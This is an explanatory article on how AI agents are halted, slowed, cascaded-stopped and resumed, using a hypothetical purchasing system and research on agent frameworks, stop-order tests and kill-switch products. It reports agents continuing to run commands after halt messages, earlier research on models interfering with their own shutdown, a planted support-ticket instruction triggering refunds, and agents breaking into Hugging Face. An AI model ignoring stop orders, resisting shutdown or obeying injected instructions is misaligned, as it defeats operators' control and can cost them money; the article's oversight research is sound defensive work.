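# Halting and restarting AI agents: stopping early, slowing down, stopping dependent agents, and resuming

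## What is being stopped, and the four patterns

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, while an agent with access to a mail account can send the email itself, read the reply and act on it. Because agents act, the organisations that run them need ways to halt them. Most agents also do useful work, so their operators need ways to slow them down and restart them. Four patterns cover these needs: stopping an agent before it does harm, slowing an agent instead of halting it, stopping the agents that depend on a stopped agent, and resuming work after a stop.

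Each of these is harder than switching off a machine, because an agent consists of several pieces of software, often on different computers with different owners. Stopping one piece can leave the others running.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes the harness, the program that turns that text into action. It calls the model, reads the reply, carries out the requested actions, returns the results to the model and repeats until the work is done. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request, which the harness may refuse.

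That distinction matters for stopping. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a professor of law, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model emits a request, and nothing happens until the program that holds the mail account executes it. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown likewise has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness is ordinary software, and Perez points out that ordinary measures will stop it whatever the model writes. An operator can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection.

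Several other parts surround the model and the harness:

- **Tools** are the programs and outside services that the harness calls, such as a database or a bank's payment system.
- **Credentials** are the passwords and digital keys that open those services.
- **Memory** is whatever the agent has stored for later use, from a log of the conversation to saved instructions.
- **Sub-agents** are agents that another agent has started to do part of its task.

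Sub-agents are easy to lose track of. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may start sub-agents or pass work down long chains in ways operators cannot always see.

### An invented example: the purchasing system

As a hypothetical example, a company buys its supplies through a system of agents. A coordinator receives purchase requests from staff and directs three sub-agents. The quotes agent collects prices from suppliers, the contracts agent drafts and files agreements, and the payments agent pays invoices. The payments agent makes 6 payments a minute, averaging £400 each, so it pays out £2,400 a minute. One supplier has its own agent, which calls the purchasing system from outside to ask about orders and submit invoices. The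 company rents a model from a provider, runs its harness on a cloud firm's server and pays through its bank.

The five countries' cyber agencies describe a similar scenario in their guidance. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Stopping the procurement agent would be sensible, but the tool would still be compromised, and the other agents could still be acting on false information they had already received.

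### What keeps running after a stop

Suppose a manager at the invented company stops the coordinator. The payments agent has its own harness, its own bank credential and a queue of invoices, so it keeps paying them.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, lists what can remain active after an agent is stopped. Lu is writing about the environments where developers test AI systems, but the list applies equally to the purchasing system. The agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled an action for later, or launched a program that runs independently. Saved instructions, shared memory and altered configurations can also affect other software after the original run has ended. Lu adds that stopping an agent can trigger new activity if another program is set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. For example, if the company had a backup script that resubmitted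 unpaid invoices whenever the payments agent stopped sending its signal, stopping that agent would cause payments.

Designs that make agents more reliable can make it easier to mistake a partial stop for a full one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first kept everything in one container, an isolated environment on a server, so a container failure lost the whole session. The company's engineers then separated the harness, the sandbox where the agent runs code, and the session log. Now, if a sandbox container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, and the service can build a new container if the model tries again. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last recorded event.

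This clearly helps anyone whose agent has been working for hours, but it also means that killing one container or harness process may not end the run. To stop the run, the operator has to end the session itself or block whatever would restart it. The same design also gives the operator a good point of control. For custom tools, the service keeps login tokens in a vault outside the sandbox, and a separate proxy fetches them for each call. Removing a token from the vault should cut off the tool, however many harnesses are running.

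### Six places to halt an agent

Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agent. The table follows his account but uses "harness" for what he calls "the program".

| Place | What a halt there does | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions that the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts off a tool | The harness, which may retry, switch tools or find another route | Organisation deploying the agent |
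| The agent's server | Shuts down the harness | The model, for its other users; a new copy of the harness elsewhere | Deploying organisation or cloud firm |
| The model's servers | Ends replies to requests | The harness, with tool calls already under way | Model provider |
| Computing hardware | Withholds access to processors | Processors already in use, since export controls cover acquisition and not operation | Chip maker or regulator |
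| Power supply | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Effects on other systems; the cut may also corrupt logs | Utility or data centre |

The order of the rows is not a shutdown sequence, and Perez does not claim the list is complete. He adds another place from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Those agents communicated through a shared store of software components, where someone could also have intervened.

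The purchasing company can act directly at only some of these places. It can cut the payments agent's access to the bank and shut down its own harness. It can stop sending requests to the model, but it cannot switch the model off for anyone else, and it does not control the processors or the provider's power supply. Hardware and power are mostly matters for governments and infrastructure firms. An ordinary deployer will nearly always stop an agent at the tool interfaces or on the deployer's own server.

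No halt at any of the six places reverses what the agent has already done to other systems. Perez calls this the "blind spot" of stopping: sent messages stay sent, and orders, payments and changes to records stay in place. An in-flight action is one that the agent has already sent to a tool or outside service but that is not yet complete when the order to stop arrives. For example, a bank may have received a payment instruction but not yet carried it out. Whether anyone can still recall the payment depends on the bank.

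### Pause, cancel and terminate

People use "stop" for at least three different operations. They differ in what happens to the agent's unfinished work.

A pause keeps the agent's state so that the work can continue later. Many agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, pause when an action needs a person's approval. According to *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the software suspends the run, saves its state and continues once the person decides. A saved record from which an agent can continue is called a checkpoint.

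A cancel ends the task but lets the agent clean up first. For the payments agent, cleaning up might mean releasing money it had reserved and recording which invoices it had paid. For a tidy ending, two of Joshi's rules for harnesses require that every tool call a person saw start later appears as finished, failed or not run, and that the harness records exactly one reason why each piece of work ended. Without that reason, Joshi notes, work that finished and work that died look the same.

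To terminate an agent is to end its process at once, with no clean-up. Engineers of industrial machinery have long distinguished this from a controlled stop. Perez cites a standard that separates cutting the power immediately from cutting it after a controlled stop. The faster option is not always safer, because an abrupt halt in a chemical plant can cause the release of material that the operators wanted to prevent.

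The company faces a milder version of the same choice with its payments agent. If it terminates the agent after a payment is sent but before it is recorded, the invoice will look unpaid, and a restarted agent may pay it again. Cancelling avoids that problem but takes longer. If cleaning up includes finishing a batch of 20 invoices, another £8,000 will go out over three minutes and twenty seconds. A company that suspects fraud may well prefer to terminate the agent and risk an incomplete record.

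### Cooperative and enforced stops

Stops also differ in how they take effect. A cooperative stop works only if the agent or its harness checks for the order and obeys it. An enforced stop comes from outside the agent, for instance by withdrawing its credentials, network access or computing power.

*Airlock* (2026) compares several agent frameworks and concludes that halting work already under way is "mostly cooperative", and that the only way to force a stop is to kill a process. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a cancel reaches some tools only when their code next reaches a waiting point, and it does not stop others at all. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the program that receives a cancel "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The CrewAI framework has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and on the number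 of iterations. These are limits of the designs, not measurements of how often stops fail in practice.

Perez argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* similarly argues that a convincing instruction to stop does little if the agent can go on using its tools. Cooperative stops are still useful. They are usually the only way to get an orderly clean-up, because the harness, unlike the bank, tracks which tasks are half finished.

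The two distinctions combine. A message telling the payments agent to drop its queue and close its records is a cooperative cancel. If the company kills the harness process on the server, that is an enforced termination. If it has the bank suspend the payments credential while the harness saves a checkpoint, that is an enforced pause.

An enforced stop can still be partial. Suspending the payments agent's credential prevents it from paying anyone, but the contracts agent may keep filing agreements that commit the company to future payments.

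### The four patterns

Pausing, cancelling and terminating are operations on an agent. The four patterns describe when an organisation uses these operations, how far it takes them and how it reverses them.

| Pattern | What triggers it | What it changes | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive stop | A forecast, a warning sign or a planned event, before harm has occurred | Halts an agent or blocks a particular action | Other agents, and in-flight actions |
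| Gradual slowdown | Signs of trouble that do not yet justify a halt | Cuts speed, permissions or independence in steps | The agent itself, within tighter limits |
| Cascading stop | A stop of an agent on which others depend | Passes the stop to dependent agents and to sub-agents | Unrelated agents, and outside agents beyond the organisation's control |
| Resuming | A time fixed at the start of the pause (scheduled resume) or stated evidence (staged restart) | Returns the agent to work, at once or in steps | Whatever ran during the pause; in a staged restart, the remaining limits also stay in force |

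One incident in the purchasing system could easily involve all four patterns. The company might pause the payments agent before the bank's planned maintenance, a pre-emptive stop. If a few invoices looked odd, it could make fewer payments per minute and send the larger ones to a person for approval. If it stopped the coordinator, it would also have to stop all three sub-agents. It can refuse calls from the supplier's agent but cannot shut that agent down. The company might then restart payments at a fixed hour, or at a low rate until someone had checked the first batch against the invoices.

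The names are descriptive, and vendors and standards bodies use others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "graceful degradation" for an agent keeping part of its functionality after some functions fail. This resembles a gradual slowdown, but a fault causes it, not an operator's decision. Their "graduated autonomy", an incremental increase in an agent's independence, is close to a staged restart but also applies to first deployment. Lu's "coordinated shutdown" is roughly a cascading stop. The Australian Government's *Decommission* statements on agentic AI require agencies to "decommission" individual agents by securely shutting them down. Perez quotes a "'stop' button" from the European Union's AI Act and an "emergency shutdown" from Korean law.

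Some of these labels sound alike but mean different things. Perez uses "hard stop" for revoking a system's identity and authorisations, and "soft stop" for collapsing its permissions or its access to tools. Either can come from outside the agent, so his soft stop is not the same as a cooperative stop. A vendor's "stop" button could likewise pause, cancel or terminate, and a buyer has to find out what it does to saved state, running tools and live credentials.

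## Whether a stop order takes hold

A stop order passes through several pieces of software before the agent stops, and each of them can delay or lose the order. The payments agent in the purchasing example pays out £2,400 a minute, so it pays out another £40 for every second the order takes to work.

### The path of a stop order

A stop order begins as a click in a control panel or a command from another program. The control software records it where the harness can find it, for example by setting a "stop requested" flag in a database. Nothing changes until the harness reads the flag. Harnesses commonly do this by polling, or checking at intervals, such as every 30 seconds or once per turn of the agent's loop. The control software can instead send a signal directly to the harness, which is faster, but the harness still has to reach a point where it can act on the signal.

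A safe point is a place in the program where stopping leaves no action half done. The payments agent has a natural safe point after it records one invoice as paid and before it takes the next from the queue. If the harness checks for stop orders there, it will detect one within about 10 seconds. If it checks only between batches of 20 invoices, it may take more than three minutes to detect one. A harness waiting for a reply from the model or the bank may not check until the reply arrives.

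Once the harness detects the order, it needs time to clean up. Operators often allow a fixed grace period for this and terminate the process by force if it is still running at the deadline. Unix-like operating systems provide a signal for each step. The first requests an exit and lets the program run its clean-up code, and the second ends the program without running that code.

How long a grace period should be depends on the agent's slowest action. If a call to the bank can take 15 seconds, then with a five-second grace period the harness will sometimes be killed after sending a payment but before recording it. A ten-minute grace period avoids that, but gives a faulty agent ten more minutes to work unless the harness refuses new tasks as soon as it detects the order.

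In the worst case, the delays add up. Suppose the order takes 5 seconds to arrive, the harness polls every 30 seconds and the grace period is 60 seconds. If the agent keeps paying throughout, about £3,800 leaves the account. If the harness takes no new invoices once it detects the order, the figure falls to about £1,400. Neither sum includes payments in flight, which forced termination does not stop.

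### Asking the model to stop

An operator can also give the order to the model as text, in the hope that it will stop requesting actions. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often this works. Each agent had the routine job of logging in to a server, checking its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and writing a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a message that the operation had been halted and that it should run nothing more. An agent counted as stopped only if it ran no further commands.

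OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop when told to halt in any of 40 trials. In half of the trials, the halt message arrived inside the output of a command, and no agent mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and every agent acknowledged it. The agents ran about 2.5 further commands on average whether or not they acknowledged the message.

When Munirathinam repeated the test with the message in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. A further experiment used a simulated task and six models: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. The agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials, or 23%. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and no other model stopped in more than 5 of its 20.

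In another version of the same experiment, the harness scanned every tool result for the halt message and ended the agent's loop when it found one. It stopped all 120 trials that contained the message and none of the 60 that did not. Munirathinam describes this result as deterministic because the loop cannot continue once the message arrives. The trials confirm that the mechanism worked with six models' tool calls, but they do not measure the models' willingness to stop.

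This is a small pilot by a single author, and the main task had only four harmless steps. Some of the agents that continued may have been wrapping up rather than defying the order, for example by running two more read-only checks and then reporting the halt. But if an agent that pays invoices wrapped up this way, 2.5 more actions would mean another £1,000 paid out. Munirathinam also cites earlier research in which some models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. An operator should therefore send the order to the harness, which can end the loop whatever the model writes next. Telling the model as well may produce a tidier ending and a useful record.

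### Four guarantees that operators expect

A harness usually relies on an agent framework for its pause, cancel and timeout functions, so an order can reach the harness and still fail because of how the framework works. *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint, tests those functions in detail. The results below are the work of one independent researcher, Sajjad Khan, who also built the repair that the preprint proposes. Khan has published the code and logs.

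Khan sets out four guarantees that an operator would reasonably expect about "gated effects", which are actions on the outside world that the operator has placed under a stop control.

- **B1, approval:** no gated effect of the run happens between the pause and the person's decision.
- **B2, rejection:** an effect that the person rejects never happens.
- **B3, resuming:** each effect happens at most once, even if the run stops and continues.
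- **B4, cancel and timeout:** once the software has reported the stop, no further effect of the run happens.

An effect "happens" once the tool can no longer take it back on its own. With an email, the effect happens when the tool hands it over for delivery, not when the tool prepares it. The guarantees also set no limit on how long a person may take to decide, so a pause must hold for three hours as reliably as for three seconds.

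No vendor promises B1 to B4 in these words. Khan infers them from function names and documentation. For example, the manual for LangGraph, a widely used framework, describes pausing "graph execution", and the graph is the whole workflow, not one branch. Khan calls a failure to meet the guarantees a "contract mismatch" and leaves the frameworks' developers to say whether a given behaviour is a bug or a design choice. In either case, a payment that the operator rejected can still go out.

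### What six frameworks did

Khan's main tests use no AI model. A model would only have added randomness, since the framework decides what runs during a pause. Each test is a very small workflow of ordinary functions, with a log that records when every effect happens. Khan defined what would count as a failure before running each test. The verdicts were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

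The table gives the results for six open-source frameworks. LangGraph appears twice, because Khan tested both its Python version and its JavaScript version.

| Framework | Action in a parallel branch runs during an approval pause | Completed action repeats on resume | Cancelled work still lands | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes, with a deadline set outside the framework |
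| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes, with a deadline set outside the framework |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No; it refuses to set time limits on tools it cannot cancel |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes, but it reports the timeout only after the action has landed |

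Khan ranks the fault in the first column as the most serious. Frameworks run independent branches of a workflow in parallel to save time. When one branch reaches an approval request, the framework suspends that branch but lets an action in a neighbouring branch go ahead. This breaks B1 and also B2, because the action has already happened by the time anyone can reject it. A faster reviewer would not help, because in every failing test the neighbouring action finished within the same workflow step, before the software returned control to anything that could deliver a decision.

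Five of the six frameworks had this fault. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human input only after a tool has run, so it has no pause for an action to bypass. Khan therefore excludes it from the count rather than treating it as a pass.

To find out which actions still run while a workflow is paused for approval, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval request. All 577 actions that were parallel to the request and in the same step ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch. For developers who use LangGraph, these results suggest putting the approval request directly before each consequential action rather than in parallel with it.

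The other faults have different causes. When they resume, both versions of LangGraph rerun the interrupted step from the beginning. If the step made a payment and then asked for approval of something else, it makes the payment twice. LangGraph's documentation warns that steps restart this way. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work and do not redo it.

Whether a cancel works depends on how the programmer wrote the tool. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread, a separate strand of activity inside the program, kept running after the framework reported the cancel and then completed its action. Khan also tried a tool written in an interruptible style in three of the Python frameworks, and there the cancel took effect. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, the action went through even with a tool written in that style, because JavaScript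 has no way to interrupt that kind of task. An operator who sees a "cancelled" status cannot tell which kind of tool was running.

Timeouts varied most. The refusal by OpenAI's toolkit is arguably the best of the failures to comply, since the developer learns about the problem before the agent is deployed. CrewAI's behaviour is awkward because the program that set the deadline has to wait past it, and the action still takes effect.

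### How often the main fault occurs

The tests without a model show what the frameworks allow. The parallel-branch fault causes trouble in practice only if a model also requests a consequential action in the same turn as another action. Khan measured how often four models did this on three tasks that earlier runs had shown to be prone to it, running each task 100 times. The workflow ran on LangGraph, with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another.

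| Model | Runs in which the action happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 (18%) |

The action went through in all 215 cases where a model issued the two requests together. Khan acknowledges that the earlier tests had made this nearly certain. How often models combine the requests is more informative, and it varies widely between models and tasks. GPT-4o behaved similarly on two other frameworks, with 121 failures in 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

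Khan chose tasks that tend to trigger the fault, so the 18% does not estimate how often stops fail in ordinary use. Khan also examined τ-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o or a Claude model used tools in 431 turns, and 71 of these included a consequential action. None of the 71 combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup, the pattern behind the 215 failures. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o issued two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns that included one, while Claude never did. In those 9 turns, approving or rejecting one action would not have held back the others.

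That habit depends on the task, so it offers limited reassurance. When Khan wrote five tasks that each called for two independent consequential actions, such as deploying software and sending a notification, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. A payments agent processing unrelated invoices has this kind of task. Hostile input can also cause the pattern. In a test where a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, the models produced the pattern in 121 of 400 runs, and each time the refund went out during the approval pause.

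Reports from users support some of the findings better than others. Khan found 13 public incident reports that match the faults: six of repeated actions, two of cancelled work that carried on, and five about parallel approval requests. None of those five describes an action going through while someone was deciding. Operators may not have noticed, but so far the only evidence for that fault comes from Khan's experiments.

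### Temporal as a comparison

These results might lead a developer to use a "durable execution" engine instead. Such an engine records each completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash (a later section explains how). Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, one of the best-known of these engines.

Temporal prevented the repeated actions. A payment-like action happened only once, even after Khan shut down the program doing the work and forced a fresh copy to replay the entire history. The other faults remained. An action in a parallel branch went ahead while the workflow was waiting for a decision, and an action that overran its deadline still took effect. Cancelling worked only if the task sent "heartbeats", regular signals that it is still running, because Temporal delivers a cancel in its reply to a heartbeat. A task that sent none never received the cancel, and its action took effect.

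Khan does not fault Temporal for this, whose documentation describes cancelling as cooperative and does not imply that waiting in one branch pauses the others. A company that moves its agent to such an engine would therefore fix one of the four problems and need something else for the other three.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is to check each action at the last moment before it leaves the system. The check belongs to a separate program, called SoundGate, which sits between the agent's tools and the outside world. A tool has to submit every consequential action to the gate and may carry it out only if the gate answers "release". The submission names the run and the action, for example "refund for order 512", and states whether a person must approve it. The gate then applies these rules in order:

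1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework can still mishandle its branches and threads, but the gate stops the resulting errors from reaching the bank. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate, no action went through during a pause. The gate also blocked every fault Khan had found in the six frameworks, and it worked on Temporal without modification.

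A gate that blocked everything would pass those tests too, so Khan also checked whether the gate interferes with legitimate work. In 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench, it released all 20 changes the agent submitted. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change, in episodes lasting 30 to 40 seconds. If the gate saves every decision to disk before answering, so that a crash cannot erase it, the typical delay rises to around 10 milliseconds. Either delay is trivial for an agent that makes one payment every 10 seconds.

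Meeting the gate's conditions takes more work. The most important condition is that every consequential action must pass through the gate. The connecting code is short, 22 lines in Python, but someone has to find every tool that can change anything outside the system, and any tool they miss will bypass the gate silently. Khan recommends adding network restrictions that let the tools connect only to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error message that the developers will notice. Khan's versions of these restrictions run only on Linux, and actions that do not use the network, such as writing to a shared folder, need separate restrictions.

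Duplicate detection works only if the action carries the same name each time the agent attempts it. If the harness generates a new name for every attempt, such as a random code at the moment of payment, the gate cannot recognise a repeat. An invoice number would work well because it stays the same across attempts.

The gate itself can also fail, and every action that depends on it then has to wait. Khan considers this the right outcome for irreversible actions. A held action also waits indefinitely if nobody approves or rejects it. Khan tested a small timer program that rejects an action once its time is up, and the rejection stood even when a valid approval arrived later.

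Khan argues that a framework that runs branches in parallel will let some actions through during a pause unless it runs consequential branches one at a time or checks each action against the state of the pause before releasing it. The framework's developers could build in this check, but Khan prefers a separate gate because many organisations run several frameworks in several versions, and one gate can cover them all without waiting for each developer to fix the problem.

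That is a reasonable case, though it comes from the gate's own designer. Khan used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design obeys stated rules, on a model of the gate's central logic, then compared the model with the running code. Testing and verification exposed two defects during development, one of which could have caused the gate to release the same action twice. The proofs do not cover the rest of the system, including the operating system and the code a company writes to connect its tools.

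### Which payments still go out

Suppose the purchasing company builds its payments harness on the Python version of LangGraph, runs payments on worker threads, and lets the harness work on several invoices at once. Whether a payment goes out after a stop depends on the kind of stop the company ordered and how far the payment had got.

| State of the payment | Event | Without a gate | With a gate |
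|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has the instruction but has not carried it out | Any stop | Goes out, unless the bank can recall it | The same |
| In a branch that runs beside an approval request | Pause for approval | Goes out during the pause | Waits, if the company has marked it as needing approval |
| After the approval request on the same branch | Pause for approval | Waits | Waits |
| A worker thread is about to send it | Cancel | Goes out after the harness reports the cancel | Does not go out |
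| Already made, earlier in the step that asked for approval | Resume | Goes out a second time | Does not go out again |

The gate in the second row can let payments through during a pause, because it holds only those that the company has marked as needing approval. If the company requires approval above £5,000, a typical £400 invoice in a neighbouring branch will still go through, as the rules allow. To stop all payments, a manager has to cancel the run, suspend the bank credential, or require approval for every payment from that moment.

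Card payments happen in two stages. An authorisation reserves the money, and a capture takes it. Khan treats each stage as a separate action with its own decision. If a manager approves the authorisation and later rejects the capture, the supplier receives nothing, but the reservation stays in place until someone releases it. The company has to choose which stage a person decides on, and the capture is the more sensible choice because it is harder to reverse.

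### Blocking a relaunch

An agent can also be started again after a stop has taken full effect. Server software often restarts programs that exit unexpectedly, and it may treat a forced termination as a crash. A schedule may launch the agent on the hour. A work queue may send an unfinished invoice to another copy of the harness, and an employee who sees that payments have stopped may restart the agent manually. A coordinator agent might also restart it, which is one reason a stop has to reach connected agents too.

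SoundGate ties its cancellations and its record of released actions to a particular run. If the payments agent restarts as a new run, neither applies, so the new run could pay an invoice that the old one had already paid. To prevent this, the company would need a separate check against its own list of paid invoices.

Before ending the process, the company should therefore switch off the automatic restart and the schedule, hold the queue and suspend the bank credential. With the credential suspended, a copy that starts on a forgotten server cannot pay anyone. If the agent's start-up script requests a new credential each time it runs, the company has to block those requests too.

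Security vendors have begun to sell products that stop AI agents. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, announced an "AI Kill Switch" on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. When an administrator triggers it, the product is supposed to stop the running agent, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the customer's network. It also records each action in a log.

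These are the vendor's claims, and the announcement contains no test results. The block on relaunching covers only "the targeted host or host group", meaning the computers the administrator has selected, so it would not stop someone from starting an agent on another computer. CrowdStrike says the product is available immediately, but at launch it stops agents only at a gateway that their traffic passes through. The ability to stop them on the computers where they run is due "soon". Until then, an agent whose traffic does not cross the gateway may keep running, and the buyer would have to rely on the network cut-off.

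The administrator also has to pick the right agent while there is still time. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, makes this objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, comparing a kill switch to a brake, which "doesn't tell you when to press it".

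## Stopping an agent before harm occurs

An operator with a working kill switch still has to decide when to use it. This is hardest before harm has occurred, because the operator has to act on a schedule, a running total or a forecast. A pre-emptive stop therefore needs a trigger, meaning a measurement and the threshold at which to stop the agent. Four kinds of trigger are common.

| Trigger | What the operator measures | Where the threshold sits | What usually follows |
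|---|---|---|---|
| Planned event | Time left before the event | The time the agent needs to finish or save its work | A pause with a known end |
| Hard limit | Money, time, steps or retries used so far | A figure fixed before the run | The harness ends the run or asks a person |
| Forecast about a run | Estimated probability of failure or harm | The point where the expected loss exceeds the cost of stopping | A pause, a review or the end of that run |
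| Dangerous capability | The model's results in tests of dangerous skills | The point where testers can no longer rule the skill out | A pause in work with the model that lacks adequate safeguards |

### Planned events

Suppose the bank closes its payment system for maintenance at 22:00. If the payments agent is still working then, some instructions may fail or hang, and the company may not know which invoices it has paid.

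The company knows the time in advance, so it only has to work out how long the agent needs to reach a safe point and doesn't have to estimate a probability. If the order takes 5 seconds to arrive, a batch of 20 invoices takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and the last call to the bank takes up to 15 seconds, the agent needs up to 3 minutes and 40 seconds. A pause order at 21:55 leaves a margin. Pausing five minutes too early delays about 30 payments without losing any.

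### Limits on spending, steps and retries

A hard limit stops an agent when a running total, such as elapsed time, reaches a fixed figure. *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises developers to set a maximum running time, a memory allocation and a budget of tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for). It also recommends defining "termination triggers", conditions under which continuing is pointless, and pausing at fixed points, such as after the agent has made its plan, to decide whether to continue, change or end the run.

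*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used similar limits in its experiments, capping each run of a coding agent at 100 turns, two hours of work and either $9 or $26, depending on the model. A limit on retries stops an agent from endlessly repeating a failing action. The purchasing company might allow three attempts to pay an invoice, then have the harness set it aside for a person while other payments continue.

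A spending limit has to count each payment before the money is sent. Suppose the payments agent has a limit of £20,000 and has already spent £19,600. If five worker threads check the total at the same moment, each calculates that a £400 payment is within the limit, and the agent ends up spending £21,600. The harness can prevent this by reserving each amount against the limit before it sends the payment.

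Records of past runs can show where to set a limit. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on a laptop with 500 software problems, allowing up to 100 steps for each. No run produced a correct answer after step 60, so a 60-step limit would have saved computing power without losing any correct answers. That figure applies to one fairly weak model, which solved 18.8% of the problems. A stronger model working on longer tasks could need more steps.

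AWS advises developers to loosen limits that agents never reach, which makes sense for computing budgets but is poor advice for limits meant to contain damage. If the payments agent never comes near its daily spending cap, the company has no reason to raise it.

Fixed limits also apply whether or not the agent is still making progress. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) tested a system in which one agent drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the loop stops when successive drafts no longer change in meaning. On 60 test questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than a fixed number of rounds, with no significant difference in quality. When a language model also judged each draft, the judging used more tokens than stopping early saved.

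### When an alarm justifies a stop

With a forecast, the operator has to decide how much risk is enough to justify a stop. The rule is to stop when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the run will cause harm, *L* is the avoidable loss and *C* is the cost of stopping. The avoidable loss includes only what a stop can still prevent, so it leaves out payments that the bank will carry out anyway. The cost of stopping includes delays, lost work and the time staff spend checking.

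Suppose a faulty run of the payments agent puts £20,000 at risk, which is 50 payments or a little over eight minutes of work. If stopping the agent costs £1,000, it is worthwhile when the chance of losing the £20,000 exceeds 5%.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 90% of the runs that will go wrong and on 5% of those that will not. The chance that a run with an alarm will go wrong also depends on how common bad runs are. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 runs.

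| | 1% of runs go wrong | 0.1% of runs go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 100 | 10 |
| Alarms on bad runs | 90 | 9 |
| Alarms on good runs | 495 | About 500 |
| Risk after an alarm | About 15% | About 1.8% |
| Expected avoidable loss | About £3,080 | About £350 |
| Decision if a stop costs £1,000 | Stop | Let the run continue |

The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but when bad runs are rarer, a larger share of its alarms come from good runs. To set a threshold, a buyer therefore needs an estimate of how often its own agents go wrong, in addition to the vendor's detection and false-alarm rates.

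Whether an alarm justifies a stop also depends on when it comes. At a risk of about 15%, a stop that costs £1,000 is worthwhile only while at least £6,500 of losses can still be avoided. On these figures, stopping the agent is no longer worthwhile once it has made 34 of the 50 payments.

### Forecasting failed runs

Much of the research on forecasting is meant to reduce computing costs by ending runs that are predicted to fail. A failed run is not necessarily harmful, but predicting failure involves the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as predicting harm.

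For StopLoss, Liang and colleagues trained small language models on coding runs with known outcomes. The monitor checks an agent at step 5 and every three steps after that. It reads the latest three actions and their results, estimates the chance of failure and ends the run if the estimate reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to stop no more than 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set. They tested the monitor by replaying completed runs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of software problems.

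With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor stopped 1.0% of the runs on Verified that would have succeeded and 5.0% of those that would have failed. On Pro, the same threshold stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded (40 runs) and 43.5% of those that would have failed (30 runs). The researchers suggest that this is because runs on Pro are longer, which gives the monitor more chances to raise an alarm. Operators should therefore recalibrate a monitor when they move it to a new kind of task.

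Liang and colleagues also give a break-even rule for computing costs. Early stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if *g* > *m* + *r*, where *g* is the share of running costs it saves, *m* is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and *r* is the share of runs it stops among those that would have succeeded. When Claude Opus 5 monitored runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, early stopping saved 16.0% of the running costs but monitoring added 44.9%, so the cost per solved task rose by about a third.

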